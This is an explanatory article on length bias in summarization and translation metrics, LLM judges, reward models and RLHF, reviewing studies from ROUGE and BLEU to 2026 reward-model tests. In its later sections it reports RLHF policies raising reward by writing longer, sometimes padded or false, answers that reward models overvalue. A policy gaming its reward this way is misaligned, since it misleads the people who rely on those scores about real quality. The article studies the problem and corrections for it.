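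Lin reports correlations of up to 0.99 between ROUGE and human scores on 100-word summaries. But the summaries in each comparison had the same length limit, and the human scores measured how much of a reference's content each summary covered. The correlations therefore don't show that ROUGE can fairly compare a 50-word summary with an 80-word one.

### What happened when systems chose their own length

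That comparison became routine after 2015, when researchers moved to neural summarizers and dropped the fixed length. They also replaced recall with F1, arguing that F1 can penalize long summaries. Sun, Shapira and colleagues (2019), in *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length?*, tested whether it does. They varied the output length of four systems on CNN/DailyMail, a dataset of news articles with reference summaries. One system copied sentences from the start of the article, one picked sentences at random, one (TextRank) picked the sentences most central to the article, and one was a neural summarizer.

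For all four systems, F1 rose steeply with length at first and then declined slowly. None gained from going beyond 100 words. But the 16 published and baseline systems that Sun and colleagues re-examined produced summaries averaging between 43 and 85 words, a range in which longer summaries generally score higher. Even random sentences improved from an F1 of 0.245 at 43 words to 0.296 at 85.

Sun and colleagues therefore divided each system's F1 by the F1 of random sentences of the same average length. A ratio of 1.40 means that a system scores 40% higher than random selection. Six of the 16 systems show the effect:

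| System | Average length | F1 | F1 of random sentences | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural extraction with compression | 43 | 0.362 | 0.245 | 1.47 |
| TextRank, limit of 50 words | 50 | 0.345 | 0.259 | 1.33 |
| Bottom-up neural summarizer | 55 | 0.412 | 0.272 | 1.52 |
| Pointer-generator with coverage | 62 | 0.392 | 0.280 | 1.40 |
| TextRank, limit of 70 words | 71 | 0.363 | 0.288 | 1.26 |
| First three sentences of the article | 85 | 0.401 | 0.296 | 1.35 |

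A baseline that copies the first three sentences had outscored many neural summarizers, and it produced the longest summaries of the 16 systems. It ranks fourth on F1 but eleventh on the ratio, behind several of the neural systems it had beaten. The system that compresses its extracted sentences rises from near the bottom on F1 to third on the ratio. Length does not explain all of the rankings, since the bottom-up summarizer is in the top two on both measures.

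The ratio may overcorrect for length. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that short summaries can more easily outscore random text of the same length by a large factor than long summaries can. Guo and Vosoughi (2023), in *Length Does Matter*, applied the same normalization to 14 metrics, and for five of them the resulting rankings of summarizers agreed less with human ratings of coherence. Their own adjustment, which estimates the effect of length from data and removes only part of it, reduced agreement for just one metric.

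People's ratings also rose with length when they were asked about coverage. Sun and colleagues showed raters the opening sentences of articles, cut at different word limits. On a scale from 1 to 7, average informativeness rose from 4.13 at a 50-word limit to 5.22 at a 110-word limit. Ratings of verbosity for the same texts showed no clear pattern. The rise in informativeness is not evidence of bias, because each longer version contained everything in the shorter one and more. An evaluation that measures only coverage will therefore favor long summaries, even if every rater answers correctly.

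### BLEU and the brevity penalty

In translation, the main danger was rewarding output that was too short. *BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) introduced a metric based on precision. It calculates what share of the output's single words, pairs, triples and four-word sequences appear in a reference translation, then takes the geometric mean of the four shares. A word is counted only as many times as it occurs in a single reference, so if the output is "the" seven times and the reference contains "the" twice, single-word precision is two sevenths. This limit keeps a system from raising its score by repeating words that are likely to match, but the system can still leave out difficult words without losing precision. In one of the paper's examples, the output is just "of the", while the references have 16 to 18 words. Both words and the pair appear in the references, so single-word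 and word-pair precision are perfect.

Adding recall would be the obvious remedy. Papineni and colleagues rejected it because BLEU can use several references, which may translate the same source word differently. If three references read "I always do", "I invariably do" and "I perpetually do", the output "I always invariably perpetually do" recalls more of their words than "I always do", and is a worse translation. They instead multiplied the precision score by a brevity penalty:

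BP = 1 if c > r

BP = exp(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

Here c is the length of the output and r is the length of the reference closest to it in length. An 18-word output with a 20-word reference gets exp(1 − 20/18), or about 0.89, and loses about 11% of its score. The output "of the" would keep less than a thousandth of its score. Papineni (2002), in *Machine Translation Evaluation*, likens the penalty to a cheating detector. BLEU computes the penalty from the total length of a test set, so short and long sentences can offset each other.

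BLEU has no separate penalty for long output because extra words already reduce precision. A 22-word output that includes all 20 words of the reference has a single-word precision of 20/22, or 0.91. Being two words too long therefore lowers the score about as much as being two words too short, and the best length is close to the reference's.

### Why neural translations came out too short

Neural translation systems later made the brevity penalty important in practice. These systems write one word at a time and end with a stop symbol. They compute the probability of a translation by multiplying the probabilities of its words, each given the source sentence and the words so far. Each probability is below 1, so the product shrinks as the translation gets longer.

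This would do no harm if the model gave early stopping a low enough probability. Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, trace the problem to cases where the model overestimates the probability of stopping. Because the translation has ended, no later words can lower its probability to correct the error. In their example, the empty translation of a sentence about Olympic rowing has a log-probability of −10.1, or about 1 in 24,000. A 12-word translation whose words each had a probability of 0.4 would be even less likely.

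In practice, systems rarely returned empty translations because they did not search thoroughly. They used beam search, which keeps only a fixed number of the most probable partial translations at each step. The empty translation of the rowing sentence started in 622nd place, so a narrow beam would have dropped it immediately. A wider beam finds more probable translations, and these were often shorter and worse. Murray and Chiang's Russian–English system shows the decline:

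| Beam size | Output length relative to reference | BLEU | BLEU with word reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 24.9 | 26.5 |
| 150 | 0.81 | 22.5 | 26.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.31 | 3.7 | 25.7 |

At a beam size of 1,000, 37.3% of the translations were empty. BLEU fell so far because of its brevity penalty. At a length ratio of 0.31, the penalty multiplies the precision score by about 0.11, so that score must have been about 34, compared with about 28 at a beam size of 10. Without the penalty, BLEU would have ranked the beam size of 1,000 higher, even though it often produced empty translations while the beam size of 10 produced nearly complete sentences.

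The word reward in the last column is a fixed bonus, γ, for every word of output:

adjusted score = log-probability + γ × number of words

Murray and Chiang set γ by translating about a thousand sentences, raising it when the outputs were shorter than the references and lowering it when they were longer. This brought the length ratio to between 0.98 and 1.02. Dividing the log-probability by the number of words worked almost as well. Their English–French system didn't need the correction, because with a beam of 10 its translations were already slightly longer than the references.

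The word reward is designed to favor longer output, but it does not lead to endless padding because the reference lengths determine the size of the bonus.

### Do learned metrics avoid the problem?

Newer metrics compare meaning instead of exact words. BERTScore, for example, matches words by their numerical representations in the language model BERT, so synonyms can count as matches. Length can still affect the scores. Sun and colleagues used five such representations to compare the opening sentences of articles with reference summaries, and in all five, similarity rose with length up to about 100 words.

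Guo and Vosoughi tried to separate length from quality by shuffling summaries among articles. Long and short summaries are then equally irrelevant to the references, so any remaining link between length and score should come from the metric. On news articles, moving a shuffled summary up ten percentiles in length raised its predicted ROUGE score for single words by 0.46 points out of 100, compared with 0.72 before shuffling, but lowered its predicted BERTScore by 0.42. These opposite effects were measured on irrelevant text and may differ in strength for good summaries.

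The most thorough recent evidence on translation comes from *Penalizing Length* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which studied quality estimation metrics. These metrics score a translation without a reference translation. Some, such as CometKiwi from the COMET family and Google's MetricX-24 QE, are trained on human ratings. Others are language models prompted or fine-tuned to list a translation's errors, with a fixed deduction for each error.

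Zhang and colleagues first took professional translations, which they treated as error-free, and lengthened them from one segment (a sentence or two) to five. All six metrics scored the longer passages lower in all ten target languages. On a 100-point scale, MetricX-24 QE deducted 4.0 to 8.0 points and the language model Qwen3-8B deducted 5.4 to 13.5. A minor error costs 4 points on that scale, so Qwen3-8B's deductions were equivalent to about one to three extra minor errors. The smallest drops among the six metrics, under 2 points, are weaker evidence of length bias because even a professional translation may contain an occasional flaw.

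These drops were found by comparing translations of different source texts, so they would not affect a choice between two translations of the same passage. They would affect a developer who filters training data by score, because good long passages would fail the cutoff more often than good short ones.

A second experiment compared a shorter and a longer translation of the same passage. Two professional annotators checked each of the 1,759 pairs and judged the translations equally good, so an unbiased metric should score the shorter one higher about half the time.

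| Metric | Prefers shorter, from English | Prefers shorter, into English |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 QE | 56.4% | 51.9% |
| CometKiwi | 50.4% | 60.4% |
| xCOMET-XL | 52.4% | 53.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.9% | 48.9% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 40.6% | 42.2% |

The learned metrics tended to favor the shorter translation, but not consistently across languages. Gemini-2.5-Flash favored the longer one in 19 of the 20 language settings and showed no preference in the other. The two smaller language models were close to neutral, although Qwen3-8B had deducted the most for added segments. How a metric scores added content therefore does not predict how it scores wordier phrasing. The preferences might be stronger for larger differences in length, since about 60% of the pairs differed by 20 tokens or fewer, in passages of several hundred tokens.

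Zhang and colleagues trace the deductions in MetricX-24 QE to its training data. Developers train and test most learned metrics on single segments, according to *Extending Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation to Book-Length Documents* (2025). Human scores add up the errors in a text, so few long examples have a perfect score, and the metric learned to predict errors in long text. Larger versions of MetricX did no better. Training the metric to predict errors per unit of length, much as e-rater V.2 divides error counts by the number of words, reduced the problem for passages of more than three segments. Giving it a reference translation also weakened the effect but did not remove it.

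Language models can also be too lenient with long texts. In *Same evaluation, more tokens*, Domhan and Zhu (2025) asked three older models, GPT-4o and two Claude 3.5 models, to list the errors in machine translations. The models found fewer errors in a whole document than in the same document split into segments. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's error lists averaged about 300 tokens for a whole document and about 1,000 in total for its segments. The same judge may invent a few errors in a long, clean text and overlook many in a long, flawed one.

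Domhan and Zhu suggest that chat models do not usually write such long responses. Showing the model the full document but asking it to evaluate one sentence at a time made the error counts more stable, particularly for GPT-4o. However, this method cannot penalize a translation for leaving out an entire sentence.

### Scoring without a reference length

Some of these methods also work for LLM judges and reward models. Researchers can compare a system with a simple baseline of the same length, as Sun and colleagues did, or check whether good long answers are rare in a scorer's training data. They also need to test each scorer separately, because even language models given the same translation task differed in their preferences.

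The corrections that depend on a known target length are harder to transfer to open-ended questions. The brevity penalty requires a reference length r, and the word reward requires references to set γ. A question such as "How does a vaccine work?" comes with no target length or references, and two sentences may suit a child while a nursing student may need two pages. AlpacaEval supplies a reference answer to each instruction, but it is there for the judge to compare with the model's answer, not to show the right length. A prompt can state a word limit, as DUC did, but most users don't give one.

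Even for summaries, the length of the reference is partly a convention. Sun and colleagues decided against penalizing summaries that were longer or shorter than the reference, because that would assume the reference has the ideal length. They cite research in which people preferred summaries of different lengths depending on the information they were looking for. Training summarizers on human feedback avoids using a reference, but the reward model then has to learn from people's choices how much to reward length.

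## How closely do reward model scores follow answer length?

Scores from the reward models studied in 2023 followed answer length far more closely than the labels in their training data did. Scores from several newer models barely follow length among answers to the same prompt, and some newer models give correct answers lower scores for being wordy.

### How a slight imbalance became a strong correlation

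Singhal and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each of their three datasets, starting from LLaMA, Meta's 7-billion-parameter language model. For each reward model, they measured the correlation between length and score among answers to the same prompt.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels that favor the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
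| Within-prompt correlation of length and score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

How often a dataset's labels favor the longer answer is a poor guide to how strongly its reward model's scores correlate with length. WebGPT's labels favor the longer answer least often, yet its reward model has the strongest correlation. That model also learned the least beyond length, agreeing with the labels only 5.8 percentage points more often than a rule that always picks the longer answer, compared with 10.4 points on Stack and 16.9 on RLCD.

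Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a weak cue can dominate a reward model's scores. Suppose a model can detect only which of two WebGPT answers is longer. It fits the labels best by scoring the longer answer 0.23 points higher, because that lead corresponds to a 55.7% chance of winning. The preference is slight, but the scores differ only because of length, so the correlation between score and length is close to 1. Every other feature the model learns adds variation that length doesn't explain, which lowers the correlation. At a correlation of 0.72, length still accounts for about half of the variance in scores among answers to one prompt (0.72² = 0.52).

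Singhal and colleagues looked for this pattern during training. They ran five passes over each dataset and recorded the labeled winner's score minus the loser's for each pair, leaving out the first pass because it was noisy. A large positive difference means the model confidently learned the label, while a large negative one means it was confidently wrong about a pair it had already seen several times.

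For most pairs the average lead stayed near zero, so the model had learned little from them. When the researchers grouped the pairs by average lead, the share in which the longer answer was the labeled winner rose steadily with the lead. The labeled winner was usually the longer answer where the model was confidently right and the shorter one where it was confidently wrong. This pattern was clearest on WebGPT.

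The model's confident errors are stronger evidence of length bias than its confident correct predictions. People may choose a longer answer because it is more complete, so a model that rewarded completeness would also be confident about many of the pairs that the longer answer wins. When people choose the shorter answer and the model confidently scores the longer one higher, it is relying on length or on something that usually comes with length.

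Singhal and colleagues conclude that reward models may depend too heavily on a small set of easy pairs that length predicts. Removing the easiest pairs from RLCD did not solve the problem. The model's confidence on the remaining pairs clustered near zero, much as it had on WebGPT.

The direction of the correlation depends on what the labelers were judging. Singhal and colleagues also trained a reward model on Anthropic's comparisons of which answer is less harmful, and the correlation between score and length among answers to the same prompt was about −0.3. They find this unsurprising, since short answers, such as refusals, are often harmless.

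### Which changes to the data weakened it

Singhal and colleagues tried three changes to the training data. Each cell gives the within-prompt correlation, followed by the reward model's accuracy:

| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 0.72 (61.5%) | 0.55 (70%) | 0.67 (80%) |
| Balanced by length | −0.13 (52.6%) | −0.09 (61.9%) | 0.62 (73.1%) |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 0.67 (58.8%) | 0.31 (59.5%) | 0.57 (77.2%) |
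| Random pairing added | 0.35 (62.5%) | 0.37 (72.6%) | 0.43 (80%) |

To balance the data, they discarded pairs until winners were, for example, 20 tokens longer than losers as often as they were 20 tokens shorter. This brought the correlation close to zero on WebGPT and Stack but lowered accuracy by 7 to 9 points on all three datasets. Some loss was inevitable because the balanced models could no longer use the tendency of longer answers to win, and they had fewer pairs to learn from. Balancing removes at least 11% of the pairs from WebGPT, 19% from Stack and 26% from RLCD.

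On WebGPT, the balanced model did little better than chance. Its low correlation with length therefore doesn't show that balancing worked, because a reward model that had learned nothing would also show a correlation near zero. The result on Stack is more encouraging, because the balanced model was right 61.9% of the time and its scores had almost no correlation with length. It had therefore learned something about people's preferences that does not depend on length.

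The reward model trained on RLCD still had a correlation of 0.62 between score and length after the data was balanced. Singhal and colleagues take this as a sign that length bias can be hard to remove even from balanced data. But the model may have learned to reward concrete advice, which takes words to give, because RLCD's losing answers are deliberately unhelpful. Balancing ensures that the winners in the training pairs are no longer than the losers. When the policy writes new answers, those with more advice may still be longer, and a reward model that gives credit for advice will then score long answers higher. The correlation alone is not enough to tell this apart from a preference for length.

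Random pairing worked better. For a given prompt, the researchers labeled the answer that had lost as the winner over an answer to a different prompt. Adding these pairs enlarged the dataset by a quarter. The correlation fell on all three datasets, while accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly.

Random pairing was not designed to counter length bias, but there are two plausible reasons why it did. First, the new pairs are easy to get right by checking whether the answer fits the question, which gives the model a strong cue other than length. Second, the new pairs slightly favor shorter answers, because the new winner lost its original comparison, the new loser won a different one, and winners tend to be longer in these datasets.

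### Why one number can't describe the relation

The link was weaker in other early measurements. The plot of 4,000 answers in *Loose lips sink ships* shows scores rising with length, but the paper's correlations for three reward models are only 0.18, 0.28 and 0.39. Even at 0.39, length accounts for only about 15% of the variance in scores. These figures pool answers to different prompts, which can raise or lower a correlation. The training data also included harmlessness comparisons, and Singhal and colleagues' harmlessness model favored short answers.

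A correlation also treats the relation between length and score as a straight line, but it may be curved. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained reward models on 30,000 pairs from the same Anthropic collection of helpful and harmless answers. They then trained a small second network to predict a reward model's score from the number of tokens. Because length is its only input, this network learns the typical score at each length, whatever the shape of the curve.

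The curve rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then became much flatter and in some cases dipped slightly. *Reward Bias Substitution* suggests that this shape is expected if each additional token adds less new information as an answer grows. If so, part of the correlation reflects real informativeness, and corrections should not remove that part. Differences between prompts could also produce the bend, since the longest answers may respond to questions whose answers score lower for other reasons.

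The turning point at 100 tokens probably does not apply to all reward models. The answers in the WebGPT dataset average 169 tokens, yet the reward model that Singhal and colleagues trained on them had the strongest correlation of the three. But a reward model with such a turning point can show a strong correlation on answers of a few sentences and almost none on answers of several paragraphs.

Zhao and colleagues also measured accuracy separately for pairs where people preferred the longer answer (58% of their test set) and pairs where they preferred the shorter one. Their corrected models were trained with an extra objective that made the score as unrelated as possible to the fitted length curve.

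| Reward model | All pairs | Longer answer preferred | Shorter answer preferred | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, standard | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% | 23.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B, corrected | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% | 7.9 points |
| Gemma2-9B, standard | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% | 33.2 points |
| Gemma2-9B, corrected | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% | 2.7 points |

When people preferred the shorter answer, the standard Gemma model agreed with them less than half the time. The correction mainly changed which pairs the models got wrong, and overall accuracy moved by less than a point in either direction.

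Many publicly available reward models of the time also depended on length. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) describes a correction that estimates how much of a score is associated with length and subtracts that amount, without retraining the reward model. The researchers tested it with 33 reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. Nearly all the models improved, and the most effective version raised accuracy by an average of 3.11 points. This is indirect evidence of bias, because the size of the gain also depends on how often the better answer in the benchmark is the shorter one.

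### Newer models that penalize verbosity

In the most direct test of recent reward models, *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) compared five models. Three belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, one comes from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and one is an older OpenAssistant model built on the language model DeBERTa. The four newer models were at or near the top of the rankings on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench.

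The test uses grade-school math problems from the GSM8K dataset, because a solution to such a problem can be short or long and still be correct. Fein and colleagues had a Llama model with 8 billion parameters attempt each problem 100 times, then picked one correct and one incorrect solution for each problem. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then rewrote each correct solution with more explanation and context but the same final answer, and these longer versions averaged 477 words.

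Each reward model had to score the correct solution above the incorrect one. The incorrect solution stayed the same while the correct one was either concise or verbose, so a reward model without length bias should be equally accurate in both cases.

| Reward model | Accuracy, concise correct answer | Accuracy, verbose correct answer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 points |
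| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 points |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 points |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 points |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 points |

DeBERTa has the classic bias toward longer answers. When the two solutions are about the same length, its scores do not distinguish the correct one from the incorrect one. In the other condition, the correct solution is always longer, so its 83.7% accuracy there reflects the length bias and no skill at math. The same bias would presumably lower its accuracy if the incorrect solution were longer.

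All four newer models have the opposite problem. The AllenAI model usually recognizes a correct solution, but after the rewrite it does only slightly better than chance. Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to the newer models' training data, which developers had curated to remove the preference for verbose answers. If they are right, the curation overcorrected. Their explanation fits the results, but they did not test it by training a comparable model on uncurated data.

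The verbose solutions might deserve lower scores. A grade-school math problem doesn't need a 477-word solution, but excess length would justify ranking the verbose solution below the concise one, not below a wrong one. A more serious objection is that a small language model may have made mistakes while padding the text.

Another experiment makes it less likely that mistakes explain most of the drop. Fein and colleagues compared a reward model's internal activations on verbose and concise correct solutions, and took the average difference as the direction in which the model represents verbosity. They removed that component before the model calculated its score. Accuracy on verbose solutions rose from 56.2% to 75.5% for the AllenAI model and from 71.0% to 81.4% for the larger Skywork Qwen model. Accuracy on concise solutions changed by less than a point for both. For DeBERTa, the same change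 reduced accuracy on verbose solutions from 83.7% to 46.6%, which is near chance.

Removing one general direction restored so much accuracy that individual mistakes were probably not the main reason the newer models scored the rewrites lower. Still, the direction was derived from rewrites by the same Llama model, so it may capture that model's typical phrasing as well as length. Removing it also raised the Llama-based Skywork model's accuracy on verbose solutions by only 2.1 points, which was not statistically significant.

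### How a model can penalize verbosity and still score longer answers higher

Fein and colleagues also correlated length with score on RewardBench 2, and all five correlations were positive, including 0.369 for the AllenAI model. They also measured correlations within each prompt for two sets of prompts, one from AlpacaEval and one from GSM8K, using 64 answers per prompt generated by a small Llama model.

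| Reward model | RewardBench 2, prompts pooled | AlpacaEval, within prompt | GSM8K, within prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.611 | 0.168 | 0.297 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.267 | 0.134 | 0.022 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.465 | 0.088 | −0.024 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.296 | 0.065 | −0.005 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 0.369 | −0.061 | 0.030 |

The first column contains rank correlations, which compare the order of the answers by length with their order by score, and the other two contain ordinary correlations. The type of correlation makes too little difference to explain why the values in the first column are so much higher.

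Much of the contrast probably comes from pooling, since RewardBench 2 mixes prompts about safety, reasoning and general conversation. Fein and colleagues calculated both kinds of correlation for the AlpacaEval answers, which allows a direct check. Across the five models, the average absolute correlation was 0.316 with all prompts pooled and 0.10 within prompts.

Pooling cannot explain every difference between measurements. On GSM8K, the AllenAI model's scores are almost unrelated to length among ordinary solutions to the same problem, with a within-prompt correlation of 0.030. Yet padding the correct solution lowers the model's accuracy by 25 points. Both measurements use the same task and compare solutions to the same problem, so the difference must come from the solutions.

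Ordinary solutions differ in length partly because they differ in content. One may be longer because it includes a step that another skips, so a reward model that rewards the step but penalizes padding could show almost no correlation between score and length. The rewritten solutions add words without changing the result, so nothing offsets the penalty for padding. They are also nearly three times as long as the originals, a length that ordinary solutions may seldom reach. If scores rise with length at first and fall later, the correlation among ordinary solutions could fail to reflect the fall. Fein and colleagues tested only two lengths, so their experiment cannot distinguish a penalty for padding from a penalty for very long answers.

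A reward model's scores can therefore correlate positively with length on a benchmark even if the model penalizes verbosity, and neither figure predicts the other. Policy training more closely resembles the within-prompt comparison, where the newer models' correlations range from −0.061 to 0.134.

These values are far below the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues found in 2023, but better reward models don't explain the whole difference. DeBERTa clearly prefers verbose solutions, yet its within-prompt correlation on the AlpacaEval prompts is only 0.168. The prompts and the model that writes the answers must therefore matter a great deal, and the two studies differ in both.

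### Do larger models or more data reduce the bias?

There is little evidence on how model size affects the correlation with length. The cleanest comparison is between the two Skywork models built on Qwen, which share a training pipeline but have 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters. On RewardBench 2, the larger model is more accurate (85.4% against 69.8%) and has a lower pooled length correlation (0.296 against 0.465).

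The two Qwen models are nearly the same on the other measures. Their within-prompt correlations differ by about 0.02 on both sets of prompts, and verbosity lowers the larger model's accuracy slightly more (13.9 points against 11.8). Even if the measures agreed, two sizes would not establish a trend. The base model seems to matter at least as much as size. The Skywork model built on Llama has the same pipeline as the larger Qwen model and is about the same size, yet it loses only 7.5 points, and its within-prompt correlation on AlpacaEval is twice as high.

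Other comparisons of model size mostly report accuracy without measuring length bias. When Singhal and colleagues replaced their 7-billion-parameter base model with a newer 13-billion-parameter one, accuracy rose only slightly, in one case from 80% to 81.2%. They infer that size was not the main obstacle on their datasets. In *Loose lips sink ships*, accuracy rose from 57.1% to 67.5% as the reward model grew from 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters. A more accurate model may depend less on length, but it may also use length better where length predicts the label.

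Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, did measure the link with length at three sizes, for policies that they trained with DPO to summarize Reddit posts. A policy trained this way implies a reward for each answer, based on how much more probable the answer has become than it was under the SFT model:

implicit reward ∝ log (probability under the trained policy / probability under the SFT model)

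Rafailov and colleagues calculated how much of the variance in the implicit reward is explained by answer length. The share was clearly higher for a policy with 1 billion parameters than for policies with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion. It was also higher at every size when a stricter KL penalty kept the policy closer to the SFT model. They suggest that a model with limited capacity, or limited room to change, relies on simple features such as length. The implicit reward is also a sum with one term for each token, which links it to length at all three sizes, but this does not by itself explain why the share is highest for the smallest model. It is uncertain whether the result holds for separate reward models.

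In the largest experiment, *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange, labeled by users' votes. Performance improved steadily with model size and data on tests with deliberately flawed answers, such as well-written replies that miss the question, but not on tests of subjective preference. The researchers attribute this to their models becoming more neutral about style, including length, while the labels in some of the subjective tests favor longer or richer answers. If they are right, a reward model can score lower on a benchmark because it has become less biased.

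Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, argue that more data and larger models cannot solve the problem. They distinguish reward model errors caused by limited data or capacity, which scale can reduce, from errors caused by flaws in the data, which scale cannot fix. If annotators favor long answers regardless of quality, a model trained on more of their labels will learn that preference more reliably, and its bias could even get worse.

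This argument holds for bias that is already in the labels. It does not apply when a reward model relies on length because the model has not learned what people preferred, which is how Singhal and colleagues explain their results on WebGPT. Annotators preferred the longer answer in only 55.7% of the WebGPT comparisons, and a reward model that reproduced their labels perfectly would score the longer answer higher no more often than that. More data or a more capable model could reduce the bias that goes beyond the labels, but would not remove any undeserved preference for length among the annotators.

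## How much of RLHF's measured improvement was added length?

People or LLM judges may prefer an RLHF policy's answers to the SFT model's because of their content, their length, or both. Estimates of length's share range from about a third of the improvement in an early summarization project to nearly all of the added reward in one 2023 experiment. Several newer policies have improved with answers that were shorter or only slightly longer.

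### Early warnings

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained OpenAI models to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. People then compared the models' summaries with reference summaries by the posts' authors. The RLHF models had learned to write longer summaries, and the researchers noted that this could account for much of the improvement.

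To adjust for length, they fitted a logistic regression to the human comparisons. It gives each source of summaries a strength and adds a term for relative length:

log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + β × log(length of A / length of B)

Setting the last term to zero gives an estimate of how often people would prefer A if both summaries were equally long. For the largest RLHF model, with 6.7 billion parameters, this adjustment lowered the share of comparisons in which people preferred its summary to the reference summary by about five percentage points, to about 65%. Length differences also explained about a third of the gap between this model and the SFT model of the same size.

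Ratings of the same two models' summaries of news articles allow a rough estimate of length's contribution. The SFT model's summaries averaged 127 characters and scored 4.41 out of 7, while the RLHF model's averaged 175 characters and scored 5.25. An extra 100 characters was associated with a rating 0.38 points higher for the SFT model and 0.87 points higher for the RLHF model. At those rates, the additional 48 characters would account for 0.18 to 0.42 points, or 22% to 50% of the 0.84-point gap.

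The longer summaries probably deserved some of that credit. The regression removes the effect of everything that comes with length, including the extra facts a longer summary has room for. People also rated the RLHF models higher on accuracy, coherence and overall quality, but the improvement was largest in how much important information the summaries covered.

The largest reward model that Stiennon and colleagues tested undervalued brevity. They had people edit summaries to improve them, then checked how often the model and other people preferred the edited versions. When the edit made a summary longer, the model preferred it 89.2% of the time and people 88.6%. When the edit made it shorter, the model preferred it 66.0% of the time and people 76.2%.

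*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), a later OpenAI project, instructed labelers to treat each summary's length as its budget, so a 100-token summary had a budget of 100 tokens, and to choose the summary that used its budget better. With these instructions, length had no significant effect on judged quality.

Question answering rarely comes with a length limit. Singhal and colleagues list WebGPT among the earlier projects in which outputs grew longer after RLHF. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) reports that people preferred the largest model's answers after reinforcement learning to the SFT model's in 58% of comparisons, a rate that does not adjust for length. The instructions for these comparisons prioritized additional helpful information over avoiding irrelevant information, which would tend to favor longer answers.

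*AlpacaFarm* (2023), which introduced a set of tools for studying RLHF with simulated annotators, reports that its SFT model's answers averaged 278 characters. After PPO on human preferences, the average was between 496 and 683 characters, depending on how long training lasted. People preferred the SFT model to an older OpenAI model in 44% of comparisons, and preferred the PPO policy to that same model in 55%.

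Some of the added text was false. When asked who made Berlin, the SFT model replied in one short sentence that the German people did. A policy trained on simulated preferences answered the same question with a long history in which the Romans conquered the city and renamed it "Berlinium". The paper does not establish whether training improved accuracy.

A model could write long outputs and still lose most of these human comparisons. The untuned LLaMA model wrote the longest outputs, averaging 951 characters, and won only 6.5% of its comparisons. GPT-4 averaged 504 characters and won 70%.

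### Non-length reward gain

Singhal and colleagues proposed a way to measure how much of a policy's added reward is independent of length. They compare the SFT model's answers with the PPO policy's in three steps:

1. Sort all the answers into bins by length, each 20 tokens wide.
2. In each bin, subtract the SFT model's average reward from the PPO policy's.
3. Average these differences, giving each bin a weight equal to the number of answers it holds from both models.

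The result is the non-length reward gain. Dividing it by the total gain in average reward gives the share of that total gain that remains when only answers of similar length are compared.

In an invented example of the calculation with two length bins, each model writes the same number of answers, but the share of long answers rises from 20% to 80%.

| | Reward, short answers | Reward, long answers | Average reward |
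|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.0 (80% of answers) | 1.0 (20% of answers) | 0.2 |
| PPO policy | 0.1 (20% of answers) | 1.1 (80% of answers) | 0.9 |
| Gain | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Each bin holds half of all the answers, so the non-length gain is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1, or 14% of the total. The other 0.6 comes from the 60% of answers that moved to a bin where the reward is one point higher.

That 0.6 may be deserved, because the long answers may score their extra point by explaining more. The method also measures only the reward model's scores, so a non-length share of 14% does not mean that 86% of the improvement in quality was illusory.

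The results for the three datasets differ widely:

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length, SFT model | 100 tokens | 203 tokens | 59 tokens |
| Average length, PPO policy | 230 tokens | 257 tokens | 94 tokens |
| Total reward gain | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Non-length reward gain | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Non-length share | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The percentages are approximate. Singhal and colleagues report average rewards elsewhere in the paper that imply total gains of 0.70, 0.69 and 1.10, which would change the percentages somewhat.

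The 2% for WebGPT has a more serious weakness. The researchers point out that on WebGPT and Stack, the lengths before and after training barely overlap. Suppose in the example above, the SFT model wrote only short answers and the PPO policy only long ones. The average reward would rise from 0.0 to 1.1, but neither bin would contain answers from both models, so we couldn't compare them at similar lengths. The gain could come from length, better content, or both.

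When the lengths of SFT and PPO answers overlap only a little, the estimate depends on unusually long SFT answers and unusually short PPO answers. These may be answers to unusual questions, and we can learn little from them about the policy's typical answer of 230 tokens.

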